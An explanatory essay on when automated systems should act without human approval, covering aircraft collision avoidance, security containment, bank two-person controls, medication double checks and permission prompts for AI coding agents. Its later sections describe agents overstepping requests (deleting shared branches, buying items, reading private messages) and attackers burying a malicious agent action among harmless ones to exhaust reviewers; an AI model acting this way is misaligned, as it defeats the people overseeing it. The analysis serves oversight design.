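Earlier systems told pilots to pull up, but a pilot who has lost consciousness or no longer knows which way is up can't respond to a warning. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which it developed with Lockheed Martin and NASA. The system flies the recovery itself.

The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes control only when the path is about to lose its safety margin above the ground, then performs the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

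The main feature of the design is that the system waits until the last moment to intervene. Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so a system that intervened early would disrupt legitimate manoeuvres, and pilots would switch it off. An alert pilot who intended to recover would normally have started by the last moment, so inaction at that point is good evidence that something is wrong. Waiting leaves the pilot all the time in which a human decision could still work, and the pilot can override the system.

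If a pilot took two seconds to answer a request for approval, an aircraft losing 200 metres of height each second would drop 400 metres in that time. To allow for this, the system would have to send the request 400 metres higher, where many of the dives that triggered it would be intentional. Requiring approval would therefore cause more false alarms, and it would not help an unconscious pilot, who could not answer.

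In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a hard turn and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly radioed him to recover. The F-16's automatic recovery system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness. The instructor was attentive and had judged the situation correctly, but he could not control the student's aircraft.

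By mid-2019 Lockheed Martin had counted eight pilots saved in seven incidents, and the total has since passed ten. This count excludes how often the system interfered with a pilot who was in control, or failed to prevent a crash. Still, each incident is strong evidence that the system saved the pilot, because the recorded flight path shows where the aircraft was heading. The task is also unusually well suited to automation, because the ground doesn't move, nobody is trying to deceive the system, and an unnecessary recovery usually just spoils a manoeuvre and delays the pilot by a few seconds.

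### Containing computer intrusions

Deadlines in computer security vary widely, and intruders try to deceive the systems that look for them. The security company CrowdStrike measures breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. In its 2026 *Global Threat Report*, the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, down from 48 the year before, and the fastest was 27 seconds. These figures are a rough guide, because CrowdStrike sells automatic responses to such attacks and counts only the intrusions it observed.

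An analyst who is already at a screen can often investigate an alert within 29 minutes but has little chance of doing so in 27 seconds. An engineer who takes 40 minutes to answer a call at night would miss even the 29-minute average. The result of the deadline test therefore depends on the time of day. A company could require approval during the day and let software act alone at night, or it could pay for a night shift, which would make approval possible at night for the slower attacks.

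The software usually contains an intrusion by cutting a computer off from the network or by disabling a user's account. A person then investigates and either restores access or keeps the block in place. Since most containment is easy to undo, a false alarm costs whatever stops working in the meantime. Acting automatically is worthwhile if

p × D > (1 − p) × F

where p is the chance that the alert is real, D is the damage that immediate containment prevents compared with waiting for a person, and F is the cost of a false alarm. The condition holds when p is greater than F/(D + F).

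Suppose isolating a compromised machine immediately, rather than waiting for a person, prevents $20,000 of damage. If isolating an employee's laptop by mistake costs $100 in lost work, automatic isolation pays when the chance of a real attack is above 0.5 percent, so the software can be wrong 199 times out of 200 and still save money. If isolating the server that takes customers' orders by mistake costs $50,000, the chance has to be above 71 percent. A company could therefore reasonably isolate the laptop automatically but call an analyst about the server, even if the alert is the same. A company whose analysts answer quickly has less to gain from automation, because less damage occurs while it waits for them.

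A false alarm does far more harm when many machines act on it at once. In April 2010, McAfee sent out an antivirus update that mistook an essential part of Windows XP for a virus. Customers' computers quarantined the file automatically, and many then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. The Associated Press reported that about a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and turned away some emergency patients. Each computer had followed a sensible rule, but nobody had limited how many could act on the update before a person checked the results.

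A company could easily set such a limit, for example by letting software isolate up to ten laptops an hour and requiring a person's approval for any more. A false alarm would then affect ten people rather than the whole company, but a real attack that spread faster than the limit allowed for would keep spreading until someone approved more isolations. Intruders can also exploit automatic containment by making an innocent user's account look compromised, so that the defenders' software locks the user out.

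### Deciding earlier and stopping later

In these four domains, automated systems act without waiting for a person, and people make most of the judgements beforehand. Risk managers set credit limits, commanders choose when a battery may fire by itself, and engineers decide how close to the ground an aircraft may come. These decisions cover thousands of cases at once, so people can reasonably spend days on them. But they have to decide without seeing the particular case, and a rule that suits the expected conditions may do badly in others, as the Patriot's automatic mode did when many friendly aircraft were in the sky.

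The rest moves to afterward, as the power to stop the system and to examine what it did. How much damage a stop can prevent depends on how the damage builds up:

damage before the stop = damage per minute × minutes to notice, decide and stop

At Knight the damage built up over millions of small trades, so a stop at almost any point would have saved money. A Patriot missile that hits the wrong aircraft does all its damage in one action, and stopping the system afterward can only protect the next aircraft. An operator on the loop is a reasonable substitute for approval when each action is small or easy to undo. When a single action can be a disaster, safety has to depend almost entirely on the limits set beforehand.

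Later review can at least improve the limits, if it is funded. The Senate committee's bill would require the military to record how autonomous weapons select targets, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses. It would also put the Pentagon's operational testing office in charge of checking that the weapons work under realistic conditions. According to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

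## Two-person approval in banking and what it shows

Most bank payments can wait minutes or hours for approval, and banks usually require two people for the large ones. Under maker-checker control, or the four-eyes principle, one person prepares a transaction and a different person must release it. An American wire transfer settles immediately once the bank sends it. People therefore account for most of the time it takes, as Amdahl's law would predict, but banks have kept the second person.

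### From entry to release

Suppose a customer asks a bank to wire $250,000 to a supplier. The details vary between banks, but the control usually has five steps:

1. **Entry.** A clerk, the maker, types in the payee, account number, amount and date. The software stores the payment without sending it.
2. **Independent check.** A colleague, the checker, opens the payment under a separate login and compares it with the customer's original request. The bank may also phone the customer to confirm the request, which bankers call a call-back.
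3. **Limits.** The software compares the amount with the most that each employee may enter or approve. If $250,000 is above the checker's limit, somebody more senior has to approve it.
4. **Release.** The checker approves the payment and the bank sends it, or the checker returns it to the clerk.
5. **Log.** The software records who did what and when, and another employee later compares the log with the bank's accounts.

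Bank supervisors expect most of this. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, warns in *Operational risk* (2026) that giving one person or team conflicting duties without dual control may let them conceal losses and errors. *Wire Transfers* (2024) is a checklist for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks. Examiners consider whether different people grant system access, enter payments and approve them, and whether anyone who can send wires has more than one set of credentials. An employee with two logins could both enter and approve a payment, and one who grants access could do the same by creating a login for a fictitious colleague. Other FDIC examination material covers call-backs and a wire log.

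### What a second person catches

Maker-checker control works well against a dishonest employee acting alone, who would need a colleague to release the payment. It also catches mistakes, such as an extra zero, because two people rarely make the same one.

Two employees who agree to steal can get past two-person approval, and so can an intruder who has both their passwords. Banks therefore need other controls. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision lists regular reconciliation of accounts and a policy that staff take at least two consecutive weeks of leave. Whoever covers for the absent employee may notice what the pair were hiding. These controls won't stop the first theft, but they make a long series of thefts harder to hide.

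The control also fails when both people misunderstand the payment in the same way. If a criminal sends a convincing forged invoice, the maker copies the criminal's account number from it, and the checker confirms that the number in the payment matches the one on the invoice.

A little arithmetic shows how much such shared errors matter. Suppose a clerk makes a serious mistake in one payment in 1,000, and each checker misses a tenth of ordinary mistakes. If all mistakes are ordinary, one checker reduces bad payments to one in 10,000, and two checkers to one in 100,000. But if a share c of the mistakes comes from something that misleads everybody, the share that gets past n checkers is

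c + (1 − c) × m^n

where m is the share of ordinary mistakes that each checker misses. If c is 20 percent, one checker lets through 28 percent of all mistakes and two let through 20.8 percent. Even a hundred checkers would let through 20 percent. An organisation in this position gains more from giving the checker a different source of information than from adding another checker.

### How banks keep the delay tolerable

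Banks don't have two people examine every payment. Suppose that a mistaken payment puts its whole amount at risk. Without delay or errors introduced by the checker, the earlier condition for keeping a review becomes

amount > cost of the check / (p × s × u)

where p and s are again the chance of a mistake and the share of mistakes that the checker catches, and u is the share of the money that the bank could not get back. If a check costs $3, one payment in 10,000 is wrong, the checker stops 80 percent of those, and the money is unrecoverable, the threshold is $37,500. If the bank could recover half of the money, the threshold would double to $75,000.

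Approval should therefore depend on both amount and reversibility. In practice, banks set explicit thresholds by amount but account for reversibility more indirectly. The FDIC describes settlement on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's wire system, as "immediate, final, and irrevocable". The checklist includes special procedures for new payees, where a mistake is more likely to send money to a stranger.

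South Shore Bank's *Payments Approval* describes the Massachusetts bank's rules for business customers. A payment needs a second approver if it reaches a threshold and someone else at the business can approve it. If a business has only one authorised person, no payment needs a second approver, but that person may have to confirm their identity by phone or text message. This protects a sole owner against stolen passwords but not against their own mistakes.

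The bank reduces delay partly by asking for approval early. A recurring payment enters the approval queue two business days before it is due to go out, so an approver who answers the next morning doesn't delay it. A same-day wire goes to the bank for processing within ten minutes of approval. Because approvers know the daily cut-off times, they can check several payments together shortly beforehand instead of responding to each one as it arrives. An unanswered request waits indefinitely, which can make a payment very late, but the bank never treats a lack of response as approval.

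Banks can also approve the payee separately from the payment. For a supplier that a company pays every month, two people check the account details once and save them as a template. Later payments need less scrutiny because only the amount and date change. At South Shore Bank, creating or changing a template also requires approval. This approval is needed because a thief who could change the account number in a template without anyone noticing would receive every later payment.

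Most routine payments can go through without human approval. In straight-through processing, software takes a payment from instruction to settlement, checks its format, balance and limits, and refers only the exceptions to a person.

A thief who knows that payments under $37,500 need only one approval can send ten payments of $30,000, so a bank also needs limits on daily totals and some way to notice unusual patterns. This weakness matters more with AI agents, because an agent could make a thousand payments of $100 in a few minutes. A company that lets its agent make small payments without approval therefore needs to cap their total.

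Banks still require a second person to approve large payments despite competition, probably for several reasons. A single mistake can cost far more than years of checking, the log records who approved each payment, and examiners expect similar controls from rival banks, so a bank gains little by dropping them. The second approval also adds little expense because it applies to a small share of payments. It is hard to tell which reason matters most without comparing similar banks that dropped the control. The banking example also gives little support for requiring a person to approve every action of an agent, since banks don't require a second approver for every payment.

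### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, Citibank was handling loan payments for the cosmetics company Revlon. According to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), the bank was supposed to send lenders $7.8 million in interest as part of a restructuring. Instead it sent them about $894 million, mostly its own money, repaying loans that weren't due for another three years.

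Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in New York described what happened in his February 2021 findings. Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to pay the interest and restructure the loan at the same time. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and direct the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it stayed in the bank. The manual required the wash account to be entered in three fields, PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND, but the maker, a contractor in India, filled in only PRINCIPAL.

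Citibank required three people for this payment, one more than the usual maker and checker. Another contractor checked the entry, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval, writing that the principal was "going to wash". Each person looked at the setting, but all three wrongly believed that filling in the one field was enough.

Flexcube also displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't give the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the same warning would have appeared if the staff had filled in all three fields. It therefore gave them no reason to stop.

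More time or a fourth approver with the same training would probably not have helped. A useful check would have compared the total about to leave the bank with the $7.8 million that Citibank meant to send. Somebody could do that without understanding Flexcube, and so could software. Staff noticed the error the next day, after the money had gone.

Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could keep it. An appeals court reversed him in September 2022, so Citibank could recover even a "final" payment, but only after two years of litigation that it could easily have lost.

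One case can't show how often three approvals prevent such losses. When a checker notices a missing setting and sends the payment back, there is no lawsuit, so successes are much less visible than failures.

### Citigroup's London trade

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explains that the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

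The trader did check the value on the screen. But a data feed was down, and the software had replaced the missing price with −1. It multiplied 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the sale the trader had intended. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader didn't look at them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* lists 65 of them as hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and 646 as soft warnings, which a trader could dismiss. The trader dismissed all 646 with one click, without reading to the end. The warning about the basket's total value would have been the most useful, but the missing data had affected it too, so it showed only that the software could not find the value.

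The last pop-up before the sale did show the total, and the trader clicked "OK". The total was by then about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended.

| Stage | Value of the orders |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million |
| Basket entered by mistake | $444 billion |
| After hard blocks in the order system | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
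| Left after automatic suspensions | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped most of the basket, and the algorithm was set to spread the remaining sales over the day, which limited how much was sold. Even so, an index of European shares fell by about 4 percent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The staff monitoring the trading did little better than the trader. The usual monitoring desk had handed its duties to a second desk eight minutes before the order. The second desk received 284 alerts about large orders and didn't pass them on. Its staff phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

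The trader found the mistake on a different system. Eleven minutes after the order, a screen tracking the desk's overall risk showed a rapidly growing bet against European shares. The trader had expected a position of about $1 billion in the other direction, so went back to the order, saw the error and cancelled it within about three minutes.

The trader could dismiss the soft warnings alone, so this was not a failure of two-person approval. A second person would probably have refused the order after reading the final confirmation, but if they had checked only the faulty value field, they would have seen the expected 58 million. The FCA put more weight on the lack of a hard limit for the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, most recently set at $4 billion, and it would have cancelled the entire London order.

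The fines may explain why banks take such controls seriously. The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error* puts the total at £61.6 million, which is roughly $78 million, or 1.6 times the trading loss. The SEC's penalty for Knight Capital, by contrast, was under 3 percent of Knight's loss. A fine larger than the loss gives a bank a reason to pay for controls that would otherwise cost more than they save.

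### Two nurses and one medicine

Hospitals have tested two-person checks more directly than banks have. Many require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse and 2.12 with two. The second nurse prevented about 29 percent of errors, or one error in every 1,160 medicines. If each check took a minute, preventing one error would take 19 hours of a nurse's time. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted that the difference mattered clinically, though that surely depends on how serious the errors were.

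If a second approver at a bank also stopped only 29 percent of wrong payments, the threshold in the earlier example would rise from $37,500 to about $103,000. The 29 percent figure is a reason not to assume high catch rates, but it isn't an estimate for banks, because nurses and bankers do different work.

The low figure may reflect how nurses carry out the checks. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a research review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses performed over 90 percent of the required double checks. A hospital that counted signatures would therefore have found high compliance, but only about 1 percent of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse influenced the second, for instance by giving away the expected dose. These "primed" checks did not significantly reduce errors.

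An observational study of children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, found the second check "performative at best". Nurses lacked the time and staff to do it properly, and some considered it pointless for familiar medicines. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Repeating a check on something that hasn't changed adds little, so it might be better to spend the time on new prescriptions, as banks do with new payees.

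Research on whether double-checking works is limited. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the studies in that review had not established whether the checks were independent, so they provide little evidence of what properly independent checks could achieve.

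*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, seems to count against limiting checks to the riskiest cases. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. But units that did no double-checking were not clearly worse than those that checked everything, and they should have done worst if fewer checks caused more errors. Perhaps the units with selective checks introduced them because they already had many errors, or perhaps they were better at reporting errors.

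The review recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and reach a conclusion before hearing the first nurse's answer. A bank approver could do the same by writing down the expected total from the customer's instruction before opening the payment screen. At Citibank, the approver would have written $7.8 million, but would still have needed a screen that showed how much was actually going out.

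### Two-person checks and spending mandates for AI

The EU AI Act includes a two-person rule for one use of AI. An organisation may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it (European Commission, *Article 14*, paragraph 5). The rule does not yet apply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law moved the start date for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

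Like a payment threshold, the rule limits approval to the cases that matter most. If a system scanned 100,000 faces and reported ten matches, two people would have to check only those ten. The rule exists because a wrong match can harm somebody, according to the act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The preamble also allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and says the requirement should not create an unnecessary burden.

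The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception could remove the second person from some of the most serious decisions.

The word "separately" should rule out one official simply countersigning another's decision, but paragraph 5 doesn't specify what each person must see. If both look at the same blurred image beside the same "98 percent match", they are likely to make the same mistake. The nursing studies suggest it would be better to hide the score and the first person's answer from the second person, and to give that person other evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time.

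Payment systems for AI agents have so far relied on one person, the user. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, a set of technical rules for agents' purchases. If the user is present, the agent fills a shopping cart and the user signs a "cart mandate" with the exact items and price, so the agent acts as maker and the user as checker. If the user will be away, they sign an "intent mandate" beforehand with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent may buy whatever meets them. The signatures are cryptographic, so a shop or payment company can verify who signed a mandate and whether anyone has changed it since.

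For example, a user could sign a mandate to spend up to $200 on concert tickets that go on sale at three in the morning. The agent can buy them immediately while the user sleeps, and the user can lose at most $200. This is closer to a bank's spending limit than to maker-checker control, because nobody reviews the purchase before the agent pays. As with small bank payments, a user who signs many mandates also needs a limit on total spending.

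A signed mandate helps settle who authorised a purchase, but it can't establish that the user understood the purchase. If a fake ticket site deceives the agent, the agent may put the site's false description into the cart, and the user will then approve it. The user's bank or wallet app could provide a more independent check by showing the name on the receiving account, the amount and whether the user has paid that account before, all taken from the payment request rather than the agent's summary.

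## Approving each action, and why people stop reading the prompts

A developer supervising a coding agent may have to approve hundreds of actions in a single session, each through its own permission prompt, whereas a shopper who signs a cart mandate approves one purchase.

Suppose a developer tells an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the code, finds that a package is missing and writes a command to install it. Before the command runs, the software shows it to the developer and waits. The developer can allow it once, allow all commands of that kind from then on, or refuse. If the developer allows it, the agent runs the command, reads the output and proposes the next step, which may also need approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by default asked for approval before running commands or changing files. In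 August 2026, Anthropic replaced that default with an automatic check on most subscription plans.

According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, some users let the agent do everything without asking because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

An agent that works for ten seconds between prompts does 33 minutes of work in a session with 200 prompts. People took about eight seconds per decision in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). At that pace, answering the prompts adds 27 minutes even if the developer never looks away, and the job takes an hour. If the agent were ten times faster, the job would still take 30 minutes, 27 of them spent on the prompts. Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours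 a week. At 200 prompts an hour, that would mean 4,000 prompts and almost nine hours spent answering them.

The delay grows much longer when the developer leaves. If they go to lunch for an hour, the agent stops at the next prompt, ten seconds later, and waits until they return. A developer who checked every ten minutes and answered one prompt each time would need 33 hours to get through all 200. If the agent needed only a single approval at the end, checking every ten minutes would delay the work by ten minutes at most. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer complained that the prompts defeat the point of being faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

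### How users respond

Users accept nearly all of Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic reported an acceptance rate of 93 percent in March 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97 percent that August.

Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. Five percent of users allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. A Python rule permits nearly as much as allowing every command, because a Python program can delete or upload files. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter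 of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

These users have done what the competition argument predicts organisations will do, but annoyance seems to explain it at least as well as competition does. One participant interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that people who avoid AI tools fall behind those who use them, but that is a stronger reason to use an agent than to stop reading its prompts.

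A 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. If three requests in 100 deserve a refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 97 percent, and so does one who refuses three at random. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that run on its models, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. A reviewer who refused all of those and nothing else would approve more than 99 percent. Claude Code's users also reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, so they are willing to say no in other settings. The rise from 93 to 97 percent doesn't show that users became less careful either, because newer models may propose fewer bad commands.

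When Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handle the prompts, 47.7 percent said they read them carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible way to save effort if they can recognise such requests at a glance.

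Users often can't tell from a prompt what they are approving. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved everything automatically, but in 31 the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Reading that prompt more slowly would not help unless the user also opened the script.

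### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Measuring how many dangerous commands people catch requires inserting commands already known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

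Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Anthropic's classifier, a separate AI model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The reported overlaps give the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can't be the main reason they approved so many, since even fresh testers approved about five out of six. The fall may also reflect a change in who was answering, if people who click quickly get through more prompts.

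With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6 percent by only about two points either way. Whether the figure applies to developers at work is much less certain. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. Each saw only one inserted command, so the experiment can't distinguish people who never read prompts from people who missed one. Anthropic also sells the product and published the result when it made the classifier the default, so it stood to benefit if human review scored poorly.

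Other features of the experiment probably made the task easier. People tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them, and real mistakes are often less obvious than a clearly dangerous command. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. A hurried reviewer could easily approve that deletion. The catch rate at work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6 percent.

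Prompts still have some value at a rate this low. Suppose one command in 1,000 would do $1,000 of damage. If each prompt takes eight seconds to answer and labour costs $60 an hour, answering 1,000 prompts costs $133. Catching 13.6 percent of the damage saves $136, which barely covers the labour, before counting the delay. At a 5 percent catch rate, the prompts save $50, less than the labour costs.

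People did much better in Yan's experiment, where 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused these seven 59.6 percent of the time, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. They refused 68 percent of the time if we leave out a phone call to the airport, which most people reasonably approved.

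Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. People also had much more to refuse, since 39 percent of the actions were overreach, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate either effect. Another of Yan's groups saw only ten prompts, because an AI model had approved the other eight actions. That group refused 54 percent of the overreach, which was no higher than the rate in the group that saw all 18 prompts. Showing people fewer prompts doesn't automatically make their decisions more careful, although 18 may be too few to tire anybody.

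### Why people miss rare dangers

Psychologists have studied rare targets for two decades, mostly by asking people to find objects in pictures. In experiments that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people missed 7 percent of targets when targets appeared in 50 percent of trials, and 30 percent when they appeared in 1 percent. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts these results and lists later studies with mammograms, baggage scans and road hazards. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players spotted 92 percent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

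*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to examine why people miss rare targets. People's criterion, or how much evidence they want before reporting a target, rose sharply when targets were rare. Their sensitivity, or how well they can tell targets from everything else, barely changed. Professional radiologists and security officers were not reliably less affected than novices. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so studies with weak results may have gone unpublished, and the true effect may be smaller.

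Raising the criterion is partly rational. Suppose a command has a feature, such as an unfamiliar web address, that is ten times as common in dangerous commands as in harmless ones. If half of all commands are dangerous, one with this feature has a 91 percent chance of being dangerous. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance is about 1 percent, and approving will nearly always be right. But if the command could destroy a day's work, approving it at a 1 percent risk loses almost five minutes of work on average, so a one-minute check would be worthwhile. People make a mistake when they raise the criterion because danger is rare without considering how much damage a dangerous command could do.

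The shift was larger in studies where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Users of coding agents may get a similar signal, because the work usually continues without trouble after they click "yes". The harm from a bad approval, such as a leaked password, may not appear for weeks.

Other experiments suggest that people miss rare targets because their attention lapses or they press the wrong key. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to mind wandering. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that letting people correct their last answer readily reduced misses, which suggests that some were slips by people used to pressing the same key. Agent software could give users a few seconds to withdraw an approval.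 A three-second pause after each of 200 prompts would add ten minutes to the session, so it would make sense only for the riskier commands.

Inserting fake targets is another remedy. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect stubborn but found that extra trials with known targets reduce it. A company could occasionally show its developers a fake dangerous command, much as Anthropic did, and tell those who approved it. It would also learn how many dangerous commands its reviewers catch, which the approval rate doesn't measure. All this evidence comes from visual search, where participants at least look at each picture, so it doesn't cover people who approve prompts without looking.

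Repetition can cause that problem even when dangers are fairly common. People pay less attention to a browser warning the more often they have seen it, and Salerno and colleagues compare their participants' clicking to this habituation. Removing harmless prompts should help because users would see fewer prompts, and a larger share of them would deserve a refusal.

### Reviewers' attention as a budget

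If each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, asking about every action can be less safe than asking about only some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. An AI model scored each action for risk, and the simulation showed the reviewer only those above a threshold. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches a set capacity. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, the rate is 50 percent at the 50th request and reaches the minimum at the 65th.

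| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions shown at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, the reviewer stops more danger by seeing about two thirds of the actions than by seeing all of them, even though some dangerous actions then run unseen. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The assumed catch rate of 100 percent for a fresh reviewer is also far from the 17 percent in Anthropic's experiment.

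The idea still works with Anthropic's figures. Suppose a user catches 17 percent of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts of a session and 5 percent afterwards, which averages 8 percent over 200 prompts. If software approved 150 of the requests itself and left 50 for the user, the user would catch 17 percent of the dangerous commands among those 50. Even if the software wrongly approved half of all dangerous commands, the user would still stop at least as many as before. But if the software made no mistakes, the user would still approve 83 percent of the dangerous commands, so cutting the number of prompts is not enough.

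Somebody also has to decide which requests are worth the reviewer's attention. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers. The cautious one considered 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers may differ less, but a company that sets one threshold for everyone will still annoy some and alarm others.

An attacker can use up the budget on purpose. In Turan's simulation, a malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones got past the reviewer 40 percent of the time when the system sought approval for 88 percent of routine actions. When it sought approval for 26 percent, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, and that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard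 it as a core vulnerability.

Reviewers may regain their attention by resting, but lost skill is harder to recover. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get at the work they may have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents. A developer who has stopped writing shell commands will gradually find it harder to recognise a dangerous one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and training them to notice fatigue, which a company can arrange more easily than a developer working alone.

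### Watching and interrupting instead

Users who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between a user message and the next stop), compared with 5 percent for users with about ten sessions.

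Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users move from in the loop to on the loop, letting the agent run and stepping in when something needs correcting. The interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* partly support this reading, since people adjusted how closely they checked based on the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. But the same people sometimes didn't notice that their checking had become inadequate.

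The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but 91 percent of turns still ran uninterrupted. Some increase would occur even without extra vigilance, because users who have turned off the prompts can no longer refuse one and have to interrupt to object. Experienced users are also the people who kept using the product, and they may give it harder tasks.

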